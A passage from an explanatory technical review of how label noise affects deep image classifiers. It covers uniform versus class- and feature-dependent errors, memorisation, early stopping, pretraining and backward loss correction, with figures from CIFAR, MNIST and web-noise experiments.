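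Over the whole range, the number of clean examples needed rose slightly faster than α. The total number of examples rose much faster, because each clean example comes with α noisy ones. At α = 10 the total is 2,000 × 11 = 22,000 examples, and at α = 50 it is 10,000 × 51 = 510,000. Raising α fivefold therefore required about 23 times as many examples, so the total grows roughly with the square of α.

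This agrees well with the theory of Zhu and colleagues, in which halving the signal strength requires about four times as many examples. Under uniform noise, the signal strength is the correct label's lead over the others, here 1/(1 + α), so the total number of examples should grow as (1 + α)². Raising α from 10 to 50 should then multiply the total by about 21. Their bound concerns simple families of rules, and the factor of 23 rests on two approximate readings, so the close match is partly luck, but the quadratic growth is probably real.

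The 500,000 random labels at α = 50 contain no information, so a network's robustness to them is no reason to collect them. A developer who could pick out the 10,000 clean labels would do better to train on those alone. Random errors are tolerable when data are cheap to collect but expensive to check.

### How random errors cancel

Networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, 128 in most of these experiments. For each example, it computes the gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the penalty on that example. It then averages the gradients and adjusts the weights accordingly.

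Suppose the batch contains many pictures of trucks and α = 20. The clean labels all push the weights towards the output "truck". The random labels push equally often towards each of the ten classes, so on average they favour none and pull the output towards equal probabilities. With enough data, the output settles at 14.3% for "truck" and 9.5% for every other class, the same shares as in the labels.

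Rolnick and colleagues express this as a formula. If ŷₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k, the average penalty for a picture with true class t is proportional to

−log ŷₜ − (α/c) Σₖ log ŷₖ.

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean label. The second is lowest when the network gives all classes equal probability, and its weight grows with α. Training on clean labels with this penalty simulates an infinitely large batch, in which the random labels average out perfectly. Accuracy on MNIST did not fall as α increased in this simulation, but it did fall with real noisy labels, and more with batches of 32 than with batches of 256. The damage therefore seems to come from imperfect averaging rather than from the random labels' average effect.

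Most of the cancellation must happen across many steps rather than within one batch. At α = 100, a batch of 128 contains on average 1.3 guaranteed clean labels and about 127 random ones. The consistent part of the gradient grows in proportion to the batch size B, while the random part grows only with √B, so the ratio of the consistent part to the random part is roughly √B/(1 + α). For this batch the ratio is about 0.11, so a single step is mostly noise.

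This also explains why a low learning rate helps. The weights then barely change over dozens of batches, so those batches act together like one large batch. Rolnick and colleagues describe noise as reducing the "effective batch size" and found that the best learning rate falls as noise increases.

### Patterns first, individual errors later

In an ordinary training set, each picture has one label, which stays the same in every epoch (a complete pass through the data). Training often lasts a hundred epochs or more. A truck labelled "ship" pushes the network towards "ship" in every epoch, and the picture has no other label to counteract this. Errors on different trucks still cancel out in what the network learns about the features trucks share, but not in what it learns about the details that distinguish one truck from the others.

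Arpit and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with between 20% and 80% of the labels randomised. Accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the rest. The networks apparently learned general patterns first and memorised the errors afterwards.

Two further measurements support this reading. Arpit and colleagues trained a hundred copies of a network for one epoch, each from different starting weights. With real data, nearly all the copies got certain examples right and certain others wrong, as expected if they were all learning the same simple patterns. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. They also counted how many pictures were so close to a decision boundary that a change to the pixels too small to see would alter the prediction. The count rose sharply as the networks began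 to fit the wrong labels, because separating one mislabelled truck from its neighbours takes a more intricate boundary.

Liu and colleagues observed the two stages in a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform label noise. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled pictures, but later it predicted their wrong labels.

They also proved that the same thing happens in a much simpler model, a linear classifier that separates two clouds of points centred on v and −v. In this model, every example pushes the weights along its own input, with a strength equal to the gap between the recorded label and the predicted probability. Take a case with 20% wrong labels:

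1. At the start, the classifier gives both classes a probability of one half, so all examples push equally hard. The 80% with correct labels outweigh the 20% with wrong ones, and the weights move in the right direction.
2. As the classifier improves, the correct examples push less. When it gives the true class a probability of 0.9, a correct example pushes with strength 0.1 and a wrong one with strength 0.9. The totals are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the wrong labels now dominate.
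3. Along the direction v, which all the points share, the two sides balance at a probability of 0.8. This is also the noisy posterior, where the ideal learner would stop.
4. Each point also has features that hardly any other point shares. A push along those features changes the output for that point alone, and nothing opposes it. The classifier uses them to fit the wrong labels one at a time.

The last step requires many input dimensions. The proof assumes nearly as many as there are training examples, and it applies in the limit where both become very large. Deep networks are not linear, but Liu and colleagues show that wrong labels enter the gradient in the same way, through the difference between the label and the prediction.

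The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) considers the evidence sufficient to say that networks mainly learn patterns early in training and mainly memorise later. But in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learning arithmetic from partly wrong answers often began by memorising the wrong answers faster than they fitted the correct ones. An arithmetic rule may be harder to learn than what a truck looks like, so memorising is easier at first. Even with about 80% noise, the networks learned the rule internally, although their outputs still followed the wrong answers they had memorised.

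### A vote among neighbours

*The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) compares what a network has learned before it memorises to the K-nearest-neighbours method, which finds the K training examples most similar to a new input and predicts their most common label. Wrong labels change that prediction only when enough of the K examples share the same wrong label to make it the most common.

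The number of neighbours, K, matters a great deal. Suppose there are two classes, all the neighbours truly belong to the same one, and 30% of labels are flipped at random. The prediction is right 70% of the time with one neighbour, 92% with eleven, and almost always with 101. A network that has memorised its training set resembles the method with K = 1, at least near the mislabelled examples. Arpit and colleagues mention nearest neighbours as a typical memorising method, but with a large K it is very resistant to random errors.

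To test the comparison, Drory and colleagues examined trained networks' output probabilities. If 30% of CIFAR-10 labels are redrawn from all ten classes, 73% of the labels in a typical neighbourhood should be correct and 3% should come from each wrong class. The networks' average outputs were close to these proportions. On a clean version of CIFAR-10, the outputs also resembled the mix of labels among each picture's K nearest neighbours, provided the researchers chose the best K for each picture separately.

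One study derived a formula for the chance that the correct label wins a vote among neighbouring training examples, and compared it with the accuracy of networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Under uniform noise with ten classes, accuracy dropped noticeably only near the 90% tipping point, as the formula predicts. Errors concentrated in one region lowered accuracy even at low noise levels, because neighbours in that region agree on the wrong label.

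Drory and colleagues offer this as a first approximation, and they stopped training early to prevent memorisation. The approximation also does not explain why a network treats certain pictures as neighbours. Two pictures of trucks may have few pixels in common, so the network must first learn features that make them similar, using the same noisy labels.

### Stopping in time

If networks learn patterns before they fit errors, an obvious remedy is to stop training between the two. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) tested this in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, using MNIST and a network with 4.8 million weights. After 200 epochs, the network had fitted the noisy labels almost perfectly, and its test accuracy had dropped. When they stopped training after a few epochs, test accuracy stayed high. Even with half of the training labels redrawn at random,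 which makes about 45% of them wrong, the network stopped early predicted the true class for nearly all the training images, including most of the mislabeled ones.

They also proved a version of this result. Their theorem assumes that inputs fall into tight clusters, that every cluster belongs to one class, and that the network has a single hidden layer. Each class is represented by a number between −1 and 1, and any two of these numbers differ by at least δ. The theorem guarantees correct predictions after a limited number of training steps if at most a fraction δ/8 of the labels in each cluster are wrong.

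The limit comes from something close to averaging. Early in training, the network can barely tell the points in a cluster apart, so it gives them all roughly their average label. A wrong label is at most 2 away from the correct one, so a fraction ρ of wrong labels shifts the average by at most 2ρ. The correct class remains the nearest if this shift is less than δ/2, or ρ < δ/4, and the theorem's limit is half that, δ/8. With ten classes between −1 and 1, δ is at most 2/9, which gives the 2.8% limit from the previous section. The networks in the experiments tolerated far more noise, so the theorem is better at explaining the mechanism than at predicting the limit. The theorem allows errors that aren't random, but they must be rare in every cluster, so it doesn't cover a cluster of blurred trucks that workers mostly label "automobile".

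Fitting the errors, by contrast, requires the weights to move far from their starting values. If two inputs are nearly identical but have different labels, the network has to magnify a tiny difference into a large one. Li and colleagues prove that the required distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to δ/ε₀, where ε₀ is the distance between the inputs. On 3,000 MNIST digits, networks moved further from their starting weights when more of the labels were wrong.

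In practice, developers do not know in advance when the patterns end and the errors begin. They save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and choose the one with the highest accuracy on held-out examples. Under uniform noise these examples can themselves have noisy labels. If a is a network's clean accuracy, its expected noisy accuracy is

(1 − ε)a + (1 − a)ε/(c − 1),

which increases with a whenever the noise is below the tipping point. With ten classes and 40% noise, clean accuracies of 90% and 80% appear as 54% and 49%. The better checkpoint still wins, though by a smaller margin. Structured errors offer no such assurance, because a checkpoint can score higher by reproducing them.

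Published results also depend on which checkpoint is reported. A researcher who reports the best test accuracy seen at any point in training has used the clean test labels to decide when to stop, which a developer with only noisy labels cannot do. Liu and colleagues scored their strongest method on CIFAR-10 both this way and by choosing the checkpoint on separate held-out data. The held-out choice gave 91.1% accuracy at 80% uniform noise and 75.2% at 90% noise, while the best test results were 93.3% and 78.7%. The difference is modest because the method suppresses memorisation. It can be larger for ordinary training, where accuracy falls after its peak and the final network may be much worse than the best one. Zhang and colleagues' results come from the end of training, which is one reason they look so discouraging.

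### Slowing memorisation without stopping

Stopping early also ends training on the correct labels, some of which the network may not have learned yet. Some methods are therefore designed to slow memorisation so that training can continue. Arpit and colleagues compared several and found dropout the most effective. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, so the network cannot rely on a few units to store an individual example. Dropout reduced the share of random labels that a network fitted, with little loss of accuracy on real data.

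The method of Liu and colleagues, early-learning regularisation, uses the network's own early predictions. For every training picture it keeps a running average t of the probabilities that the network has produced so far. If p is the current output, training minimises

cross-entropy + λ × the average of log(1 − p·t),

where p·t measures how well the current output matches the earlier ones and λ sets the weight of the second term. For a mislabelled truck, the early predictions mostly favour "truck", so the second term resists the push towards the wrong label. For a correctly labelled truck, it keeps pushing in the right direction after the cross-entropy gradient has faded. This addresses both causes of memorisation in the linear model, the fading of the correct examples and the growing influence of the wrong ones.

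On CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, the simplest version raised clean accuracy from 82% to 89% at a stated noise rate of 40%, and from 54% to 74% at 80%. On CIFAR-100 at 80%, it raised accuracy from 18% to 30%. A stronger version, which reached the 91.1% given above, adds a second network, averages the weights over time and trains on blended images. The method depends on the early predictions being mostly right. If the network learns an error early because the error follows a pattern, the method will help preserve it.

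### Starting from a pretrained network

Most of these experiments trained networks from scratch, so the noisy labels shaped both the features and the final classifier. Developers now often start from a network that has already learned features from other data, as Zhu and colleagues did with DINOv2.

*Pre-train to Gain* (2025) reports a similar benefit from pretraining on the same pictures without their labels. The networks first learned to recognise altered versions of the same picture, or to produce similar features for them, and then trained on the noisy labels. They reached higher clean accuracy than networks trained from random weights, and the advantage grew as noise increased. Most of this advantage came from early pretraining.

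Wrong labels can still mislead a classifier trained on fixed features, but it can memorise only a limited number of them. A linear classifier with 512 features and ten classes has about 5,000 weights, far too few to fit 50,000 arbitrary labels. This limit gives less protection when there are only a few thousand examples. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) studies this case with 5,000 CIFAR images and between 2 and 1,280 feature dimensions.

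Fixed features also help to find the errors. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) selected the examples with the lowest loss, assuming that a mislabelled picture fits its label badly. Under uniform noise, 95% of the selected labels were correct. The method works because random errors tend to differ from the labels of neighbouring examples. Precision fell by 13 percentage points when the errors were class-dependent.

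The choice of loss still matters when a network is pretrained. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests CLIP, a network pretrained to match pictures with captions. The researchers kept CLIP fixed and trained only a short prompt, a small set of numbers that stand in for the words describing each class. Wrong labels did damage even though so little was trained. On CIFAR-10 at a noise rate of 20%, ordinary cross-entropy reached 74% accuracy, while two methods that limit the influence of badly fitting labels reached about 84%. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) studies noisy data in the training of large language models, on which most reward models are built.

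## Networks trained on errors that depend on the class or the input

Labellers usually confuse some classes more than others, so real errors are rarely uniform. Rolnick and colleagues tested how uneven the errors can become before a network fails. They trained four-layer convolutional networks on MNIST with 20 noisy labels for every clean one (α = 20), and skewed the noisy labels towards particular wrong digits.

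A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how skewed the noise is. At δ = 0 the noise is uniform, with the correct label making up 14.3% of the labels and each wrong label 9.5%. At δ = 1 the most common wrong label is as frequent as the correct one, and the shares of the other wrong labels decline linearly. If the correct label keeps its share, the wrong labels' shares range from 14.3% down to about 4.8%.

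The researchers also varied which wrong digits were used most often as labels. In one version these were the digits that a network most easily confuses with the true one, in another they were the digits it confuses least, and in a third they were chosen at random. To rank digits by how easily they are confused, the researchers repeatedly trained a network on a small part of MNIST and looked at its mistakes.

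Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until δ was nearly 1. A random order did only slightly more damage than one that favoured easily confused digits. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why networks often do well on real data, where errors tend to favour similar classes.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the experiment never makes a wrong label the most frequent one. At δ = 1 the most common wrong label ties with the correct label, so an ideal learner would succeed at every lower setting. The networks also had plenty of data, with 1.26 million examples if all 60,000 training digits served as clean examples. At δ = 0.5 the correct label's lead over its closest rival falls from 4.8 to 2.4 percentage points, which should require about four times as many examples, and MNIST easily provides that many. The experiment shows that networks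 can tolerate a bias towards some wrong labels while the correct label leads, but it doesn't test what happens once that lead is lost.

### When a wrong label becomes the most frequent

Oyen and colleagues did test this. On CIFAR-10 they sent each class's errors to the one, two or five classes that look most like it, which gives a spread of 1, 2 or 5. They trained 32-layer networks with four methods designed for noisy labels. One of them is MixUp, which trains on weighted blends of two pictures and of their labels. These are its clean accuracies:

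| Noise rate | Spread of 1 | Spread of 2 | Spread of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90.6% | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| 40% | 77.8% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| 60% | 12.3% | 64.3% | 76.0% |
| 80% | 5.2% | 4.6% | 28.2% |

Accuracy drops sharply near the tipping points for these spreads, which are 50%, 67% and 83% noise. With a spread of 1, raising the noise rate from 40% to 60% reduces accuracy from 78% to 12%. The other three methods reach only 16% to 23% at 60% noise. At 80% noise and a spread of 1 or 2, MixUp scores about 5%, which is worse than guessing, because the network has learned the wrong labels.

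Accuracy also drops before the tipping point. With a spread of 5 and 80% noise, the correct label has a 20% share and each of the five wrong labels has 16%. An ideal learner would still be right every time, but MixUp reaches only 28% accuracy. This four-point lead is apparently too small to detect with 50,000 pictures, whereas the MNIST networks were trained on over a million examples.

### Errors on chosen inputs

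Class-dependent errors strike every picture in a class with the same probability. To study errors that favour certain inputs, Oyen and colleagues first used artificial data, for which they knew the true probability of each class at every point. The data were points in a plane from ten overlapping clouds, one per class, with 100 training points in each. They compared five ways of placing the errors:

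| Pattern | Points most likely to receive a wrong label | Wrong label chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-x | All points equally | Mostly the more plausible wrong classes |
| Resampling | Points that are untypical of their class | Mostly the more plausible wrong classes |
| InverseResampling | Points that are typical of their class | Mostly the more plausible wrong classes |
| GapMin | Points near a boundary between classes | The second most likely class |
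| GapMax | Points far from any boundary | The second most likely class |

GapMax did the most damage, significantly reducing the clean accuracy of a small network at noise rates of only 10% and 20%. The "gap" is the ratio of the true class's probability to that of the most likely other class, and GapMax makes errors more likely as this ratio increases. For clouds of this kind, the ratio grows very quickly with distance from the boundary, so most of the errors probably fall on a small group of points. A 10% noise rate is enough to mislabel every point in a region that holds a tenth of the data, and the network then learns a false boundary around that region.

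Uniform-x had about the same effect as ordinary class-dependent noise. Under Uniform-x, the input affects which wrong label a point receives, but not whether it receives one. The damage from the other patterns therefore seems to depend mainly on which points are mislabeled. In a second data set with five dimensions, GapMax was again the worst pattern at low noise rates. But the difference between feature-dependent and class-dependent noise shrank as the number of classes grew.

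GapMax is a deliberate worst case. Tired or hurried workers are more likely to mislabel an unclear picture than a clear one, so their errors are closer to GapMin. But if workers follow a mistaken rule, such as counting pick-ups as automobiles, they will mislabel clear pictures of pick-ups as reliably as blurred ones.

Oyen and colleagues did not apply GapMax to photographs. For CIFAR-10 they reduced each picture to a short code that is similar for pictures that look alike, and averaged the codes in each class to find its centre. A picture was then more likely to receive the label of another class if its code lay close to that class's centre. With MixUp and a spread of 1, the two kinds of error compare as follows:

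| Noise rate | Class-dependent | Feature-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90.6% | 88.7% |
| 40% | 77.8% | 76.1% |
| 60% | 12.3% | 41.8% |
| 80% | 5.2% | 11.0% |

At 20% noise, MixUp's accuracy is two percentage points lower when the errors depend on the picture. The average gap over all four methods and all three spreads is only 0.3 points, with 88.2% accuracy for feature-dependent errors and 88.5% for class-dependent ones. At 40% noise, the averages are 77.3% and 78.3%, respectively. These effects are much milder than the GapMax result, so input-dependent errors are not necessarily dangerous at a low noise rate.

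Past the tipping point, class-dependent errors are worse than feature-dependent ones. At a 60% rate and a spread of 1, they give every picture in a class a 60% chance of the same wrong label, so no part of the class keeps a majority of correct labels. Feature-dependent errors are uneven, and pictures that don't resemble another class presumably keep mostly correct labels. This would explain why accuracy declines gradually under feature-dependent noise but collapses under class-dependent noise. MixUp shows the same crossover on CIFAR-100. At a noise rate of 20%, its accuracy is 65% with class-dependent noise and 63% with feature-dependent noise. At 60%, the figures are 19% and 27%.

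### Errors that more data does not correct

*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* found that feature-dependent errors did more harm, and that networks trained on Fashion-MNIST learned to reproduce many of them. The experimenters chose which pictures to mislabel using a network trained partly on another network's class probabilities, so that it gave more weight to similarities between classes.

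They also tested locally concentrated noise, which groups similar pictures into clusters and flips the labels of whole clusters, whether or not the pictures resemble another class. Clean accuracy at four noise rates was:

| Noise rate | Uniform | Class-dependent | Locally concentrated | Feature-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 84% |
| 35% | 89% | 89% | 83% | 76% |
| 55% | 87% | 80% | 68% | 57% |
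| 75% | 81% | 21% | 35% | 43% |

Feature-dependent errors are the most harmful at every rate shown except 75%, where class-dependent errors are, as on CIFAR-10. The type of image also affects which errors are most harmful. On CIFAR-100 with 35% noise, locally concentrated errors reduced clean accuracy the most, to 31%, compared with 38% for feature-dependent errors and 52% for the other two types.

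The experimenters then varied the size of the training set on Fashion-MNIST, with the noise rate fixed at 35%:

| Type of error | 1% of the training data | 10% | 40% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 70% | 82% | 88% | 89% |
| Class-dependent | 62% | 76% | 86% | 89% |
| Locally concentrated | 65% | 74% | 81% | 83% |
| Feature-dependent | 66% | 77% | 75% | 76% |

Training on all of the data instead of a tenth of it raises accuracy by seven points under uniform noise but makes no real difference under feature-dependent noise. With more data, the network gets better at separating the true pattern from random errors, but it also learns systematic errors more accurately. In the bound by Zhu and colleagues, systematic errors belong to the term that doesn't shrink as the amount of data grows.

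At this noise rate, the network matched 83% of the labels in the noisy test set. Only 65% of those labels are correct, so at least 18 of the 83 percentage points must come from reproducing wrong labels. Its 76% accuracy on the clean test set implies an upper limit of 21 points. If the two test sets contain similar pictures, the network therefore repeated between half and 60% of the errors on pictures it had never seen. It can't have memorised those labels, so it must have learned the pattern behind the errors.

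This also limits the usefulness of methods that only prevent memorisation. On CIFAR-100, at noise rates from 25% to 55%, dropout increased clean accuracy by at least 18% under uniform and class-dependent noise, and by at most 6% under feature-dependent noise. The training curves also did not reveal the feature-dependent errors. A network trained on Fashion-MNIST with such errors learned about as quickly as one trained on correct labels, and scored nearly as well on held-out pictures whose labels had the same kind of errors.

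The most harmful errors here were near the boundaries, which seems to contradict the GapMax result. The difference probably lies in how certain the true classes are. In the artificial data of Oyen and colleagues, the clouds overlap, so even the best possible classifier would often misclassify a point near a boundary, and a wrong label there does little harm. A Fashion-MNIST picture of a shirt that resembles a coat is still a shirt, and "coat" is scored as a mistake on the test set. The procedure also switches the labels of pictures that look most like another class, so in some groups of similar pictures most labels are probably wrong. At a rate of 35%, errors also have to extend well beyond the pictures nearest the boundaries.

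### Mistakes by paid workers

All these errors come from formulas, and researchers chose how strongly they depend on the input. Networks can be tested on real mistakes with CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which contain labels that Wei and colleagues collected from paid workers. For each set of human labels, they calculated the transition matrix and generated artificial labels from it. The human and artificial labels therefore have the same noise rate and the same confusions between classes, and differ only in which images of each class are mislabelled.

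A 34-layer network with ordinary training reached these clean accuracies:

| Labels | Wrong labels | Human errors | Artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker (average of three sets) | 18% | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

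With correct labels, the network reached 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-10, human errors reduce accuracy much more than artificial ones. With one worker per picture, human errors lowered it by about seven points and artificial errors by two. The gap is largest in the set with 40% wrong labels, but that set exaggerates the problem because the researchers chose a wrong label wherever one was available. This concentrated the errors on difficult pictures more than any single worker would have. The sets with one label from one worker represent ordinary labelling better, and their gap is five or six points.

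The majority vote also helps less than one would expect from its error rate. It halves the noise rate, from 18% to 9%, but reduces the loss of accuracy only from 7.4 to 5.2 points. With artificial errors, a similar reduction in noise cuts the loss of accuracy by more than half, from 1.9 to 0.8 points. A vote among three workers removes a mistake that only one of them makes, but keeps a mistake that two of them share. The remaining errors are therefore more systematic than the ones the vote removes, and each lowers accuracy more.

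On CIFAR-100, the human and artificial errors were about equally harmful. The 1.2-point gap is similar to the variation between repeated training runs, so it may be chance. Wei and colleagues found clear evidence that errors depended on the picture for only about half of the hundred classes. For the rest, the transition matrix may describe the errors well enough.

The matrix also contains some serious confusions. Each worker first chose one of 20 broad groups, such as fish or trees, and then a class within it. About 26% of the labels were in the wrong group. Most classes had fewer than four common wrong labels, and for pine trees, shrews and streetcars, workers chose one wrong class more often than the correct one. Those classes are past their tipping point, whether the errors come from workers or from the matrix. Workers were supposed to see 500 pictures of each class, but they chose "man"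 at least 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times.

Wei and colleagues also measured how quickly the network fits the label errors on CIFAR-10. They counted a picture as memorised once the network gave any class a probability above 95%, and tracked correctly and wrongly predicted pictures separately during training. The network reached this level more easily with human labels than with artificial ones. The researchers attribute this to workers making their mistakes on ambiguous or misleading pictures. That explanation is plausible, but the network can give a class a high probability without having memorised the picture in the strict sense. If workers often label the same sort of truck "automobile", the network can learn that pattern and predict the label with confidence.

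The human errors were not all of this kind. Liu and colleagues' early-learning regularisation, which holds a network to its own early predictions, raised accuracy on the 40% set from 77.7% to 83.6%. If most of the human errors had been easy to learn early, the method should have preserved them. Instead, it did slightly better with human errors than with artificial ones, for which it reached 81.9%. This fits the estimate by Zhu and colleagues that the most frequent human label is wrong for only about 4% of the pictures. Most of the damage on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from errors that make learning harder, and a smaller part from errors that make the wrong answer the best prediction.

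### Wrong pictures from an image search

In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) concluded the opposite, that real errors do less harm than artificial ones. They studied labels from the web, where a search for "ladybug" also returns pictures of flies and other insects. They collected 212,588 pictures through Google image search and had three to five workers check each picture's label. The workers disagreed on only 11% of the pictures.

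The researchers then replaced between 5% and 80% of the pictures in two standard collections with web pictures that the workers had rejected. Mini-ImageNet has 100 varied classes, and Stanford Cars has 196 classes defined by make, model and year. For comparison, they put uniform errors on the original pictures at the same rates. They used a large network in two ways, training it from random weights or starting from a version that had already learned to classify ImageNet. The table shows how far 40% noise reduced the best clean accuracy during ordinary training:

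| Collection and starting weights | Uniform errors, 0% → 40% | Web errors, 0% → 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, random | 73.1% → 56.9% | 70.9% → 64.5% |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained | 85.1% → 81.6% | 84.7% → 80.7% |
| Stanford Cars, random | 90.5% → 40.4% | 90.8% → 77.4% |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained | 91.2% → 69.3% | 91.0% → 82.2% |

Web errors did much less damage than uniform errors in three of the four comparisons, and about the same in the fourth. On Mini-ImageNet, the networks with uniform errors had a small advantage because they trained on 60,000 pictures, while those with web errors trained on 50,000. The web pictures also came from a different source than the rest of the training set, which might have affected the comparison. Jiang and colleagues checked this by building another version entirely from web pictures, with both correct and incorrect labels. Accuracy again varied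 much less with the noise rate than under uniform errors.

The difference is larger at the end of training. By then, with 40% noise, the pretrained Mini-ImageNet network's accuracy had dropped to 61% under uniform errors but only to 74% under web errors. With 80% noise, its final accuracy was 20% under uniform errors and 65% under web errors.

Jiang and colleagues take the smaller drop in accuracy as a sign that networks may not learn patterns before errors when the errors come from the web. The drop almost disappeared on Stanford Cars. They therefore warn that early stopping may be less effective for web data. The warning is reasonable, but the explanation is uncertain. Accuracy could also stay high because fitting the mislabeled pictures does little harm, even if the network fits them last. Their measurements don't distinguish between these possibilities.

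Web errors were also harder to correct. The researchers' method for noisy labels raised the best accuracy on Mini-ImageNet by 16 points under 50% uniform errors, but by only two points under web errors. One reason is that web errors had lowered accuracy less to begin with. The mislabeled web pictures also resemble the class they are labeled as, which makes them harder to detect with a method that looks for badly fitting labels.

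### Which pictures carry the wrong labels

The two studies of real errors disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Wei and colleagues compared human errors with artificial ones that had the same confusions between classes, while Jiang and colleagues compared web errors with uniform ones. The more important difference is how the errors affect pictures that belong to the classes.

Suppose 500 training pictures are labelled "ladybug" and 40% of the labels are wrong. Under web noise, 300 of the pictures show ladybugs and 200 show something else, often an insect that belongs to none of the hundred classes. Nearly every ladybug in the training set has the right label. Under uniform noise, 200 of 500 ladybug pictures are labelled as other classes. A network that pools the labels of similar pictures would get almost 100% agreement on "ladybug" under web noise and 60% under uniform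 noise.

In this example, a higher noise rate mainly leaves fewer ladybugs to learn from, along with distracting pictures that share the label. It doesn't bring the ladybugs closer to a tipping point. A network might well learn to call a fly a ladybug, but a test set without flies wouldn't show this. The finding that web errors do little harm therefore applies to pictures from the listed classes, and may not hold for a system that is given pictures of flies in use. Rolnick and colleagues had seen something similar when they added randomly labelled CIFAR-100 pictures to CIFAR-10.

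For Stanford Cars, Jiang and colleagues note that a Honda Civic looks like a Honda Accord from the side but not from the front, so errors between the two cars concentrate on side views. These are feature-dependent errors, broadly like those in CIFAR-10N. The accuracy figures suggest that these errors rarely outnumbered the correct labels for a given view, or that most of the rejected pictures showed something else, but the study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

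Visual similarity can make a label error more or less harmful, depending on what the picture really shows. A fly labelled "ladybug" shares features with ladybug pictures, such as legs and a leafy background, and may help the network learn them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this relevance makes label errors from the web milder. But when a truck looks like an automobile and workers label it "automobile", the similarity makes the error easier to learn, and the resulting prediction counts as wrong on the test set.

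Pretraining reduces the damage in most of these experiments because the network doesn't have to learn its features from the noisy labels. On Stanford Cars with 40% uniform errors, it raised the best accuracy from 40% to 69%. Jiang and colleagues compared seven network designs and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy did better after further training on noisy labels. Under web errors, the correlation was 0.91 on Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 on Stanford Cars. They found no such relationship when the networks started from random weights.

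The Mini-ImageNet results probably overstate this benefit, because the dataset's hundred classes come from ImageNet and the pretrained network had already learned them from correct labels. Stanford Cars is a better test because its classes are much finer than ImageNet's. Results on CIFAR-10N also support the benefit. On the set where 40% of the human labels are wrong, Wei and colleagues trained a network from scratch and reached 77.7% accuracy, while Zhu and colleagues used fixed features and reached 95.7%.

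Good features help a network recognise which pictures belong together, so correct labels can outweigh the errors in groups where they are the majority, but good features can't help where most labels are wrong. For example, if workers label most blurred trucks "automobile", a pretrained network could learn to do the same from fewer examples than one trained from scratch, because it may recognise blur more easily.

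## Estimating and correcting the noise

Past the tipping point, a network trained on the recorded labels without correction learns the wrong answer, but someone who knows the transition matrix can still recover the right one. If workers label 60% of trucks "automobile" and never mislabel automobiles, a kind of picture that receives both labels must include trucks, and the proportions of the two labels determine what share are trucks. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains more generally that, with a known matrix, different clean posteriors produce different noisy ones, so a learner can recover the clean posterior from the noisy one. This requires the matrix to be invertible.

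### Backward correction

Suppose workers label 10% of trucks "automobile" and 30% of automobiles "truck":

| True class | Recorded "truck" | Recorded "automobile" |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Automobile | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to change the loss for two classes so that such errors cancel on average. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the method to any number of classes and applied it to deep networks. They call it backward correction. It replaces the loss on the recorded label with a weighted sum of the losses on all the labels, and the weights come from the inverse of the matrix. If L_T and L_A are the network's losses for the labels "truck" and "automobile", the corrected losses are

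recorded "truck": (0.7 L_T − 0.1 L_A) / 0.6 ≈ 1.17 L_T − 0.17 L_A

recorded "automobile": (0.9 L_A − 0.3 L_T) / 0.6 = 1.5 L_A − 0.5 L_T.

A true truck gets the first loss 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. In the average, the L_A terms cancel, leaving exactly L_T. The same calculation for a true automobile gives L_A. With enough data, training any network on the corrected loss is therefore equivalent to training it on clean labels.

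The price is variance. Let a and b be the flip rates for trucks and automobiles. The 0.6 in the formulas is 1 − a − b, the determinant of the matrix, and the two corrected losses differ by (L_A − L_T)/(1 − a − b). Here is what happens to a true truck when the network gives "truck" a probability of 80%:

| Flip rates a, b | 1 − a − b | Loss if recorded "truck" | Loss if recorded "automobile" | Average | Standard deviation |
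|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.01 | 2.30 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | −1.16 | 3.46 | 0.22 | 2.12 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.32 | 8.54 | 0.22 | 6.79 |

The average is always correct, but estimating it equally well takes almost a hundred times as many examples in the last row as in the first. When a + b reaches 1, the recorded label is unrelated to the true class, so the two rows of the matrix are identical and it has no inverse. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing a nearly singular matrix with the identity matrix before inverting it. This keeps the weights small but corrects too little.

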